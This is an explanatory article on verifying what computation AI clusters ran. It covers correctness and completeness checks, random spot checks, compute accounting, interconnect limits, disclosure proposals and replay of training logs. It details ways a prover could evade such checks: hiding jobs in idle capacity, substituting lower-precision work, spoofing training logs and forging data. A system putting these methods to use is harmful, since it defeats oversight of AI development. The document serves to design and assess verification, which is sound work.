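# Hidden and substituted work on verified AI hardware: checking that declared jobs are all that ran

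## What a verifier must check, and two ways to cheat

Verification of AI hardware means checking, from the outside, what computation a company or state has run on its AI accelerators. These are chips specialised for neural network arithmetic, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a large cluster links thousands of them. The cluster's owner reports which jobs ran on it. A verifier looks for evidence that those jobs ran as described and that nothing else ran alongside them. Checking that nothing else ran is harder, because the report contains no trace of any jobs the owner left out.

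Interest in such checks grew in 2026 with the debate over pacing AI, or slowing its development by agreement. In the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), experts weighed new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, discussed the terms on which Beijing might join a pacing deal. Verification was also a problem in nuclear arms control. As Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, seismology could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. In early 1963 Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a test ban, and Moscow offered three. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

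The tools for verifying computation are even newer. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

### The declaration

Suppose a company runs a cluster of 4,000 GPUs and declares that the cluster only served a chatbot throughout March. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the company the prover and whoever checks its claim the verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. A government can also be the prover, answering for the companies on its territory, and the verifier can be another government's agency or a third party.

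In the framework of Baker and colleagues, the declaration must include the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), users' prompts and the model's answers, the code and data of any training, and whatever else a particular check needs, such as intermediate results or figures on how busy the chips were. Much of this is commercially or militarily sensitive, so the framework relies on technology that lets a verifier test the material without reading it. The framework covers work at or above the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and does not try to catch every small job.

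### Correctness and completeness

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into four subgoals. Applied to the chatbot cluster, they come out as follows.

| Subgoal | What the verifier wants to establish | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared work ran as declared | The declared model produced the logged answers |
| 1B | Declared work obeys the rules | The model passed whatever tests the agreement requires |
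| 2A | Declarations account for all large-scale use of known data centres | The 4,000 GPUs did nothing of any size except serve the chatbot |
| 2B | No secret data centres exist | The company has no second cluster elsewhere |

Subgoal 1A is correctness, which means that the declared jobs ran as declared. Subgoal 2A is completeness for a cluster that the verifier already monitors, which means that the declared jobs are all that ran. Subgoal 1B depends on the rules, and 2B requires different methods, such as chip registries, satellite images and intelligence work.

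A verifier cannot make up for failing at one subgoal by doing well at another. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational prover will cheat where it is least likely to get caught, so the chance of detection for the whole regime is roughly that of its weakest part. For example, a flawless demonstration that the chatbot ran does little for a verifier worried about a secret training run on the same machines.

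The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear safeguards. In 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. In 1995, according to a chronology from the US Department of Energy (2021), the agency's Board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of what states declare. The agency's glossary, IAEA (2022), describes a close counterpart to a secret job on a declared cluster, in which a state irradiates undeclared uranium targets in a declared, safeguarded reactor and then removes them, now containing plutonium that the inspectors don't know about.

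"Completeness" has another meaning in the theory of proofs, which can confuse readers of the cryptographic literature on this subject. *Interactive Proofs* (Tramèr, 2019), a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives the standard definitions. A proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and sound if no cheating prover can convince the verifier of a false one. Formally, the verifier must accept a true statement with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3, and repeating the protocol pushes those probabilities towards 1 and 0. A system with both properties could show that the declared model produced a given answer, but not whether the same GPU was also used to train an undeclared model.

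### How one chip comes to hold two jobs

Whether a chip has room for undeclared work depends on how the declared job uses the chip, and training and inference use it very differently.

Training repeats a cycle. The model processes a batch of data, Xᵢ, with its current weights, Wᵢ, and a loss function L measures how wrong its outputs are. A backward pass then computes the gradient gᵢ, which shows how the loss would change with each weight, and an update rule u turns the gradients into new weights:

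gᵢ = ∇L(Wᵢ, Xᵢ)

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

The optimiser step, which updates a model's weights during training, is a convenient second dividing line. Inference, the use of a finished model, has no such step because the weights stay fixed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) counts a five-second stretch of measurement as training if and only if it contains at least one complete optimiser step.

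Inference with a language model has two phases. In prefill, the model can process all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A 1,000-token prompt may need a single pass through the model, while a 300-token answer needs about 300 passes. In each decode pass, the chip fetches the weights from memory and does little arithmetic with them, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

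Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak capacity that a job uses. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the software. A chatbot cluster can be processing requests on every GPU at every moment and still leave most of its arithmetic capacity unused.

A second job can use that slack in several ways. The simplest is time slicing, in which the chip alternates between the two jobs in short slots. Two programs can also stay in the chip's memory together while the driver, the software that passes work to the GPU, switches between them. Kimpson recorded both arrangements. In the second, training ran alongside declared inference, with target shares of a quarter, a half and three quarters of the chip.

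Some data-centre GPUs can also be divided in space instead of time, into partitions that each have their own share of the memory and arithmetic units and behave like smaller GPUs. Finally, an undeclared request can be hidden in a batch of declared ones. Inference software runs requests from many users together, so that one fetch of the weights is enough for all of them. The undeclared request only adds a few rows to a calculation that would run anyway, so there is no second program to find. The extra work must be inference on the same model, though, so this method can't hide a training run.

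### Substituted work and hidden work

The company with the chatbot can cheat in two ways. It can run hidden work, which is work it didn't declare, such as training a new model on the cluster while the chatbot serves users. This violates completeness. It can also violate correctness by substituting work that takes less compute than what it declared, such as answering users with a smaller model or running the declared model at lower numerical precision.

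A prover might substitute work merely to save money, which would harm the customer. A verifier of an international agreement is more concerned with how the prover uses the capacity that the substitution frees. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the published peak rates of NVIDIA's A100 chip as 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. Suppose the chatbot needs 60% of the cluster's capacity when run as declared, in 16-bit numbers, which leaves 40%. If the company secretly runs the chatbot in 8-bit numbers and reaches the same fraction of the peak rate, the chatbot needs only 30%, which leaves 70%. In general, a declared job that needs a share h of capacity leaves 1 − h, and substituting a version that runs γ times as fast leaves 1 − h/γ.

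A verifier who believes the declaration would assume the chatbot uses 60% of the machine and look for hidden work in the other 40%, but nearly 80% of the machine would be available for hidden work.

This is why a limit on hidden work usually rests on an assumption about declared work. Kimpson and colleagues, who ask how much secret computation a power meter can rule out, explicitly assume that the declared computation really ran, and note that a power meter alone cannot confirm this. Baker and colleagues raise the same concern about compute accounting, which checks whether declared jobs add up to a cluster's capacity. A prover can overstate how much computation its jobs took, for example by claiming to have run a job more times than it did, and so get credit for chip time it spent on something else.

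The check on correctness also depends on the check for hidden work. Forging a plausible record of a training run can take a lot of computation, and Baker and colleagues note that ruling out large undeclared jobs limits how much the prover can use for forgery. So a verifier can't finish one check and then move on to the other, because any slack in the check on correctness leaves room for hidden work, which gives the prover more means to defeat the check on correctness.

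### Commitments and random spot checks

Repeating every declared job would take a cluster about as large as the prover's, so verifiers plan to check a sample. The sample is informative only if the prover cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones the verifier will check.

A commitment prevents this. The prover, or a device on its network, feeds each record into a cryptographic hash function, which returns a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the record gives an entirely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second record with the same fingerprint. The verifier receives the fingerprints early and stores them. Later it picks some, demands the original records, hashes them, and compares the results. If the fingerprints match, the records are the ones that existed when the fingerprints were made. The verifier can't reconstruct a record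 from the fingerprint alone, but it could identify a short, guessable record by hashing every likely candidate, so the prover has to mix a random number into such records before hashing them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) builds on this idea. In its design, taps on a data centre's outside connections hash incoming and outgoing traffic. The verifier holds only the hashes, and when later challenged, the prover sends the underlying data to a secure facility for checking.

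A commitment fixes a record without making it true. A company that answered with the small model and logged the large one has committed to a falsehood, and somebody still has to find it, for example through re-execution, which means running the job again and comparing the results. The arithmetic of the search is simple. Let a share f of the records be false, and let the verifier draw n of them at random. Each draw lands on an honest record with probability 1 − f. All n do so with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the verifier catches at least one false record with probability

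1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 5%, this comes to about 95% for 60 checks but only 40% for ten. The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so 60 checks work as well for ten billion conversations as for ten thousand. Smaller shares need more checks, roughly 3/f for 95% confidence. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges find misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% probability.

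These odds are good against substitution on a useful scale. If the cheaper version uses half as much computation, a company that wants to free a tenth of its chatbot's computation must falsify a fifth of it, and at f = 20% the chance of passing 60 checks undetected is less than two in a million. The verifier must weight its sample by the computation that each record claims, since a few very long documents can use more than thousands of short questions.

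The formula also assumes that checks are never wrong. If re-execution detects only half of the false records it checks, the effective share drops from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance that 60 checks catch at least one falls from 95% to 78%. False alarms also add up. At a rate of 1% per check, an honest company has a 45% chance of at least one in 60 checks. Some forgeries are false in very few places. Baker and colleagues mention training histories stitched together from different runs, where only the joins are wrong. Random sampling would probably miss the joins, so tests that need little compute and can be run on every segment look more promising.

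None of these refinements helps detect a job that the prover never recorded, because f is the share of false entries among the recorded ones. Suppose the chatbot company logs a million genuine conversations in March while a hidden training run takes 30% of the GPUs' time. Then f is zero, and the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0 for every n. The verifier could replay every conversation, find each one correct to the last digit, and still know nothing about the training run. Replay can't check declared idle time either, because if a GPU is logged as idle between two and five in the morning, the verifier has no job to rerun.

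Evidence that the prover's list of jobs is complete has to come from outside that list, from what the chips could have done in the time available, the current they drew, or the data that left the building. The IAEA concluded in its Bulletin that nobody can deal effectively with the completeness of nuclear declarations without a high level of cooperation from the inspected state, and a data centre's owner would likewise have to let somebody install the meters and taps. Each instrument also misses some activity. The taps of Cankaya and colleagues hash traffic whether or not the prover would have chosen to log it, but at the outer boundary they cover only the traffic that crosses it. They are meant to stop the results of a hidden job from getting out, and do not directly prevent the job from running.

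## Adding declared jobs up to a cluster's capacity

Compute accounting relies on the fact that a cluster can do only so much computation in a given period. If a verifier counts the chips, confirms every declared job, and finds that the jobs needed all the computation the chips could do in that period, then no capacity was left for hidden work. The verifier can reach this conclusion without searching for hidden work directly.

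Let C be the most computation the cluster could have done in the period, and let m₁, m₂ and so on be the least computation with which the prover could have completed each confirmed job. Hidden work then amounts to at most

C − (m₁ + m₂ + …).

The remainder only has to be smaller than the smallest violation that matters, such as a training run above an agreed size. Most of the difficulty is in establishing m, because a prover can overstate how much capacity its jobs used.

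The term has a second use in AI regulation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses it for counting the compute that went into one model, to see whether the model crosses a legal threshold. A developer near a threshold gains by underreporting compute, unlike a prover with a hidden job, who gains by overreporting it.

### Sampling chips instead of records

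The idea of ruling out one job by accounting for others goes back at least to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model that took 5.76×10²³ operations to train. Shavit wanted to show that no forbidden training run had taken place, partly by proving which runs the hardware had performed.

In this scheme, each chip's firmware saves fingerprints, at random moments, of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The prover must supply a record of the training run that produced each fingerprint. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of who owns which chip, check them for tampering, and compare the stored fingerprints with the prover's records.

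Shavit samples and does not add anything up, but the inspectors draw from a list of chips, which the prover does not write. A hidden training run, though missing from the prover's job records, leaves fingerprints on chips. The chance that a randomly chosen chip carries one is

q = H/(aTN) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)).

H is the size of the hidden run in operations, a is the number of operations one chip can do per day, T is the length of the run in days, and N is the number of chips the prover owns. The first factor is therefore the share of the chips that the run must occupy. The second factor is the chance that a chip saves at least one fingerprint during a monitoring period of Tₘ days, if it saves an average of f per day. As with spot checks of records, inspecting s chips exposes the run with probability 1 − (1 − q)ˢ.

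Shavit calculates that if an owner has 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, inspectors need to carry out about 24,300 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a training run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model (3.14×10²³ operations). For a run of 1.27×10²⁶ operations, they need only 60.

These figures assume that the hidden run uses its chips' full computing capacity. No real run does, so a real one would need more chips and be easier to find. The assumption favours the prover, which is appropriate when calculating the most a prover could hide.

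Shavit also concedes that the firmware cannot reliably distinguish neural network training from other heavy computations that AI chips run, such as climate models. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

### Affirmative and negative claims

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how declared jobs could be added up and compared with a data centre's capacity. The operator keeps a register of jobs, and a verifier confirms them, for example by re-running parts of them in a facility that both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The evidence can consist of affirmative claims about what chips did and negative claims about what they cannot have done.

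"These 1,000 GPUs spent ten days training this model" is an affirmative claim. To subtract the job from the cluster's capacity, a verifier has to know how much computation it took, and confirming that the job happened does not establish that. Scher and Thiergart give the example of recomputation. The backward pass of training needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so chips often discard some and calculate them again. A training run that requires 10²⁵ operations may then execute 1.5×10²⁵. If the verifier subtracts the larger number, a prover that recomputed less could use the difference for other work.

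This gap is the difference between two measures of utilisation that engineers use. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the floating-point operations (FLOPs) that the job requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation counts all those the chip executes. In the example, model utilisation is 40% and hardware utilisation is 60%. A sensor outside the chip can at best estimate hardware utilisation, but the sum of declared jobs depends on model utilisation.

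Baker and colleagues face the same problem in their version of compute accounting. Secure computers check that declared jobs are reproducible and that the jobs' compute adds up to a total estimated from sensors such as power meters. They describe estimating the best utilisation that a given job could reach on a given cluster as an open research problem. A verifier needs that estimate to set m.

A verifier can avoid this problem by checking a negative claim, such as that a cluster is not running large training runs. The method Scher and Thiergart develop furthest limits the interconnect, the links over which chips exchange data. A large training run spreads over thousands of chips that must keep pooling their gradients, while a chatbot needs far fewer chips per copy of the model, and only text goes in and out. So a verifier could require the operator to divide the cluster into pods of 128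 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. This would hinder large training runs but not chatbots. Inspectors and cameras can confirm the wiring without seeing any code, weights or data.

Scher and Thiergart work out a possible limit from published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters:

| Traffic into or out of one pod of 128 H100s | Rate in each direction |
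|---|---|
| Pooling gradients in ordinary training | 131 GB per second |
| Pooling gradients with 10,000 times less traffic | 13.1 MB per second |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB per second |
| Text for inference (a high estimate) | 85 KB per second |

The first rate comes from sending about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds. The second takes into account research on training over slow connections, where some methods let each pod take a hundred or more steps before sharing its results and others compress the gradients about a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart multiply the two reductions and call the result rough. Even training this way would take about 100 times as long under the proposed limit. Scher and Thiergart also check pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds a few layers of the model and passes intermediate results to the next. With hundredfold compression, it would process about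 1,250 tokens a second, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's actual training.

This holds however efficiently the pods did their declared work. Even if an operator overstated the computation each chatbot answer required, the pods still could not train a large model together.

A slow connection still allows hidden work inside a pod. At 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second per GPU, 128 GPUs can do about 6×10²² operations in 14 days, about a fifth of what it took to train GPT-3. So the limit caps the size of any single training run but doesn't reduce the total amount of hidden work, and hidden inference can continue as before.

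The limit also causes practical problems. Loading Llama into a pod at 125 KB per second would take about 75 days, so operators would need a switch that opens a fast connection under supervision, perhaps every 48 hours. Pods that generate images or video might need more bandwidth than the limit allows.

A change in how developers train models could do more damage. If most of the computation goes into having a model generate material to learn from, slow links hardly hinder that part, because it is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that developers would need at least a year to adapt their algorithms to restrictions of this sort, unless AI is rapidly speeding up the research. The estimate is therefore less reliable in the situation where governments would most want a slowdown.

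Extra hardware could support both kinds of claim. In the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) design that Scher and Thiergart describe, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It could count the chip's operations or compare its memory with the declared jobs, which would strengthen affirmative claims. It could also encrypt the chip's traffic so that only approved partners can read it, which would support a negative claim without special cables. A count of operations would still include recomputation, so the verifier wouldn't know how many operations the job required. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

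### The allocation-disclosure proposal

These designs were mainly for agreements between states. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, proposed verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), a form of compute accounting that AI companies could start on their own. Companies would regularly publish how they divide their compute among research, customers and other uses, and outside auditors would check the figures.

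In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) in effect asks auditors to check correctness, meaning that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and completeness, meaning that nothing runs outside it. Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI development needs both checks. For instance, if a company promises to wait before using a new model internally, the auditors must account for all its compute to make sure that none of its internal jobs runs that model.

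Dean and Larsen (2026) set out the steps in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The company first builds a database of every job it runs, recording the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for an hour), the type of GPU and the time window. For research jobs, it also logs the owner, the code and the datasets, with pointers to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it logs the customer's or employee's access key, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output is later used in training. It also keeps transcripts, except where it has promised not to retain the data. For jobs that monitor other jobs, it records pointers to what they monitor.

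The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publishes its conversion ratios. An A100 is worth about 0.31 of an H100 by peak 16-bit arithmetic. That ratio may suit training, but the decode phase of inference would need a different one because it depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. If the ratio for one type of chip is too low, the converted hours understate the work run on those chips.

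AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that do not. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. They admit the boundary is hard to define.

The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, meaning switched off or not in use. This includes spares kept ready to replace failed machines, downtime, and new racks that have not started work. In the example, idle compute is 7% of the total. Capabilities work takes 66%, including 2% for customer traffic that the company later trains on. To slow down, the company would cut capabilities work to, say, 20% of the total and give most of the freed compute to customers.

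The idle figure leaves out unused capacity on GPUs that are running jobs, since a GPU that runs a chatbot for an hour counts as busy for the whole hour.

The disclosures might appear every two weeks. Each would explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, estimate the error rate, and describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute labelled non-capabilities really belongs under capabilities, the formula for spot checks gives about a 96% chance that the 30 draws include at least one mislabelled project. If the share is 2%, the chance is about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project is mislabelled.

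A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure, and Lifland would like governments to support the auditors. Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, then moving to financial filings or dedicated regulation with stronger penalties.

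They do not expect logging and an ordinary audit to be enough, because a company that has agreed to slow down has strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6%. That figure is an estimate for a proposed audit regime and has not been measured.

Dean and Larsen list seven types of attack. Five affect the logging, so that the database no longer matches what the GPUs did. The other two affect the step from database to disclosure: using compute outside the company's account, and classifying capabilities work as something else. They worry most about these two, which can happen without outright lying when staff under pressure come to interpret the categories generously. They also mention deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about.

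How much a 6% error matters depends on the rule. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows.

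### A worked ledger

Suppose a hypothetical prover owns 10,000 GPUs and accounts for their use over 14 days. It books 7% of the time as idle, as in Dean and Larsen's example, and the rest to declared jobs. The verifier has confirmed that all these jobs ran, but they needed 10% fewer hours than the prover booked for them.

| Entry (illustrative) | GPU-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity: 10,000 GPUs × 336 hours | 3,360,000 | 100% |
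| Booked as idle | 235,200 | 7% |
| Booked to declared jobs | 3,124,800 | 93% |
| Booked to declared jobs but not needed | 312,480 | 9.3% |
| Room for hidden work: idle plus not needed | 547,680 | 16.3% |

On paper the account balances, since idle time and declared jobs add up to 100%. Yet nearly a sixth of the cluster is available for hidden work. If each GPU performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak rate that Shavit uses for an H100, the available hours are enough for

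547,680 × 3,600 × 4×10¹⁴ ≈ 8×10²³ operations.

That is more than it took to train GPT-3 or Chinchilla, and about a third of the 2.56×10²⁴ operations used to train PaLM, a Google model from 2022. It is a small training run by 2026 standards, but thirteen such fortnights, or half a year, give 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models.

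Shavit's inspections are less prone to this weakness. A prover who stretches a hidden run over a longer time needs fewer chips at once, but inspectors get more chances to sample each chip, and Shavit finds that the odds of escaping detection rise by less than 5%. By contrast, if a ledger overstates every job by 10%, repeating the same sum every fortnight does not expose the error.

The 10% figure is plausible, since it is the difference between running jobs at 36% utilisation and at 40%. A verifier who believes 36% is the best possible will approve the hours as booked, but a prover with slightly better software can finish early.

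### Which entries a verifier can tighten

The number of chips is the most reliable figure in the accounting. Inspectors can count them, check their serial numbers against a directory, and leave cameras to check that nobody adds or swaps any. Scher and Thiergart expect such counts to be feasible within a year. Each chip's performance is also fairly well known, since manufacturers publish peak rates. The count excludes chips the company rents or borrows elsewhere, unless their owners keep accounts too.

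Idle time is the next easiest to check, because the verifier can often confirm that hardware was off instead of relying on the prover's word. A GPU without power computes nothing, as Scher and Thiergart note, and an inspector can confirm that a rack is unplugged. This works for new racks and for machines awaiting repair. Spares that must take over at once have to stay on, so the verifier needs other evidence for them, such as their energy use. If the prover could show that the hardware behind 5 of the ledger's 7 percentage points of idle time had no power, the room for hidden work would fall from 547,680 GPU-hours to 379,680, or about 5.5×10²³ operations.

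The hours booked to declared jobs are harder to reduce. A verifier can re-run a sample of a job on the same type of chip to measure how long the prover's code takes. This catches exaggerated hours but does not reveal whether faster code exists. The verifier could instead credit each job only with the hours it would take at the best utilisation anyone has demonstrated, and treat the rest as unexplained. An honest prover with mediocre software would show a large unexplained remainder every fortnight, which an agreement would have to tolerate or make the prover reduce by improving its code. Even the best demonstrated utilisation may be lower than what a well-funded prover can achieve in private.

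Recomputation could make this entry much larger than the 312,480 GPU-hours in the table. If every declared job were a training run like the one in Scher and Thiergart's example, a third of the booked operations would be repeats. A prover that could avoid all of them would free more than a million GPU-hours, over three times the table's figure. In practice, chips recompute because they are short of memory, so a prover can rarely avoid all of it, but the verifier has to work out how much was necessary for each job and cluster.

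If the verifier cannot determine the hours precisely, slow links between pods can still keep the prover from pooling them. A cluster divided into pods of 128 GPUs has 78 pods. If the 8×10²³ operations were spread evenly, each pod would do about 10²², a thirtieth of what was used to train GPT-3. If the prover instead devoted whole pods to hidden work, each could do at most 6×10²² operations in a fortnight. For a verifier concerned only with large training runs, this limit may be more useful than a better estimate of m. It helps little with a rule like the 15% cap, because many research experiments fit in one pod.

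Such a cap depends on the split between capabilities work and everything else, which is the entry that chip counts and wiring do least to constrain. Two jobs with the same GPU-hours and traffic can fall into different categories because the company uses their results differently. An auditor therefore has to read code, transcripts and project descriptions, and trust that those records belong to the jobs that actually ran.

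## Replaying logged training steps

If a prover declares a training run, a verifier can test the records by repeating parts of the run. Training is a long series of small updates, and anyone who has the weights before an update, the batch of data and the settings can recompute the weights after it. Recomputing a sample of the logged updates gives the verifier evidence about the rest, using a fraction of the compute needed for training.

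In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues turned this idea into the first scheme meant to show that a party had done the computation needed to train a model. They had two commercial problems in mind: a thief might claim to have trained a stolen model, and a hired machine in a shared training project might send back made-up results. In both cases, an honest trainer has a history of intermediate weights that a cheat lacks. A verifier of an AI agreement could use the same history to confirm a training job the prover has declared.

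### The log and the check

Every k steps during training, the prover saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights. For every step, it also records which training examples it used, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The prover doesn't have to share the training data until the verifier asks for particular batches, because the verifier can use the hashes to detect any later changes.

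The verifier then takes four steps:

1. Check the starting weights. Training usually starts from random numbers drawn from a known distribution, so the verifier applies a statistical test to each layer. If the run started from an existing model, the prover must supply a log for that model too.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and rank these moves by size within each epoch (one pass through the training data).
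3. For the Q largest moves in each epoch, load the earlier checkpoint and repeat the k steps that followed it, using the logged data.
4. Measure the distance between the recomputed weights and the logged ones, and reject the log if it exceeds a tolerance, δ.

The verifier checks the largest weight updates because genuine updates tend to be small. If a prover joins the start of one run to the end of another, the weights jump at the join. In tests by Jia and colleagues, that jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, so checking the largest update in each epoch was enough to find it. Their runs had 200 epochs of 390 steps each, so 200 random checks would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding the join.

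The tolerance is necessary because rounding differences between machines, and even between two runs on one machine, change the results slightly. These differences build up over a long run. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, by repeating its training with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. A distance of 1 in the table means the models are as far apart as two trained independently.

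| What they repeated | Largest distance from the logged weights |
|---|---|
| Single steps, each from the logged weights | 0.001 |
| The whole run of 78,000 steps | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with settings that reduce randomness | 0.569 |

An honest repeat of the whole run therefore produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. The verifier has to restart from logged weights at short intervals and choose a δ above the error of an honest segment but well below 1. In these experiments, one checkpoint per epoch was enough, and developers often save that many anyway.

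The verifier repeats a fraction Qk/S of the original training, where S is the number of steps in an epoch. With 390 steps per epoch, a checkpoint every 39 steps and one check per epoch, this is 10%. The prover's main burden is storage. For Llama 3.1 405B, with about 810 GB of weights and a step every 6.2 seconds, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps would add about 113 TB a day. The prover cannot save space by storing only hashes of the weights, because even a tiny rounding difference would give the verifier a different hash.

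### Why cheap logs can pass

Jia and colleagues define a dishonest spoof as a log that passes verification but takes less computation to produce than the training it describes. A thief who retrains the model from scratch also gets a valid log, but saves no computation. Spoofing matters to a verifier worried about hidden work because it lets a prover substitute other work for the declared training. A prover that can produce a log with a tenth of the computation that training takes can use the other nine tenths of the booked chip time for something else.

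The scheme's security depended partly on a conjecture that reconstructing a training history backwards from the final weights always takes at least as much compute as training. Later papers produced logs that pass the check but take little compute to make.

The verifier accepts any segment that ends within δ of the logged weights, so a log can pass without recording real training if every mismatch is small. The prover also chooses the starting weights and the data, which determine where a recomputed segment ends. The statistical test on the starting weights only loosely restricts that choice. Tightening δ does not solve the problem, because below a certain point the verifier would reject honest logs.

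### Committing to the random seed

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) took away much of the prover's freedom. They also set a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, in which the prover must convince the verifier of exactly which data produced a model. Jia and colleagues had considered only cheats who wanted to save computation. A proof of training data should also withstand cheats who spend more on the deception than on the training, as a government hiding a forbidden model might.

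In their protocol, the prover hashes every training example, joins the hashes together with a random number r, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the examples, and ∘ means joining end to end. The result, s, seeds public random-number generators that produce the starting weights and the order of the data. The number r lets an honest developer train on the same data more than once with different seeds.

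Changing one character of one example changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The prover must therefore fix all its data before it can know what the weights will be when any example comes up, so it cannot design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction. A prover could still try many seeds, hoping that one leads to the final weights it wants. Choi and colleagues argue informally, without a proof, that this would take an impractical number of attempts.

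### Testing what the model has just seen

The seed does not stop a prover from inventing checkpoints, and replaying every segment would cost as much as training. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for a cheaper test. They found that a language model briefly overfits to the data it has just trained on, which means that it predicts this text better than comparable text it has never seen. The effect then fades. For an example d and weights W, they measure it as

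M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

If the log is true, M should jump for a segment's examples at the checkpoint right after that segment. Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and on public checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. On average, M was highest at the checkpoint where the log placed the data, and a sample of 1% of the data usually showed the pattern. The pattern was clearer in larger models, and in the smallest Pythia model it became faint towards the end of training.

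A verifier can turn this into a significance test by finding the median jump among examples from the whole training set and counting how many of a segment's examples exceed it. If the model did not train on that segment at that time, about half should exceed the median, and the probability that 70 or more out of 100 would do so by chance is about 1 in 25,000.

A similar comparison limits how much of a segment the prover can have skipped. The verifier first finds the range that contains the lowest tenth of jumps for held-out text. Skipped examples should behave like held-out text, so about a tenth of them should fall in that range. If only 3% of a segment's examples do, the prover skipped at most about 30% of the segment. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment left out, and the measure consistently separated the complete segments from the others. This result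 is the most useful one for detecting substituted work, because a skipped example is computation that the prover claimed but did not do. The measure was much less precise for the smallest Pythia model.

With a 1% sample, these tests cost about 1.3% of the original training computation. Replaying suspicious segments costs extra.

Replay can detect data that the prover added without declaring it, which the memory test cannot do because the verifier does not have those examples to test. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% code from GitHub, to one segment, the recomputed weights differed from the logged ones by clearly more than they would in an honest rerun. The verifier still has to choose the right segment to replay, and Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected.

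The protocol also requires the prover to know all the training data in advance, so it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now a standard part of building leading models.

### Swapping the data in a genuine log

In data forging, the training and the checkpoints are real, but the prover replaces a batch in the log with a different one that gives nearly the same gradient and attributes the remaining mismatch to hardware noise. This could help a developer deny having used copyrighted or private material. Forging frees little computation, since the training did take place, so it matters mainly for rules about what data a model may be trained on.

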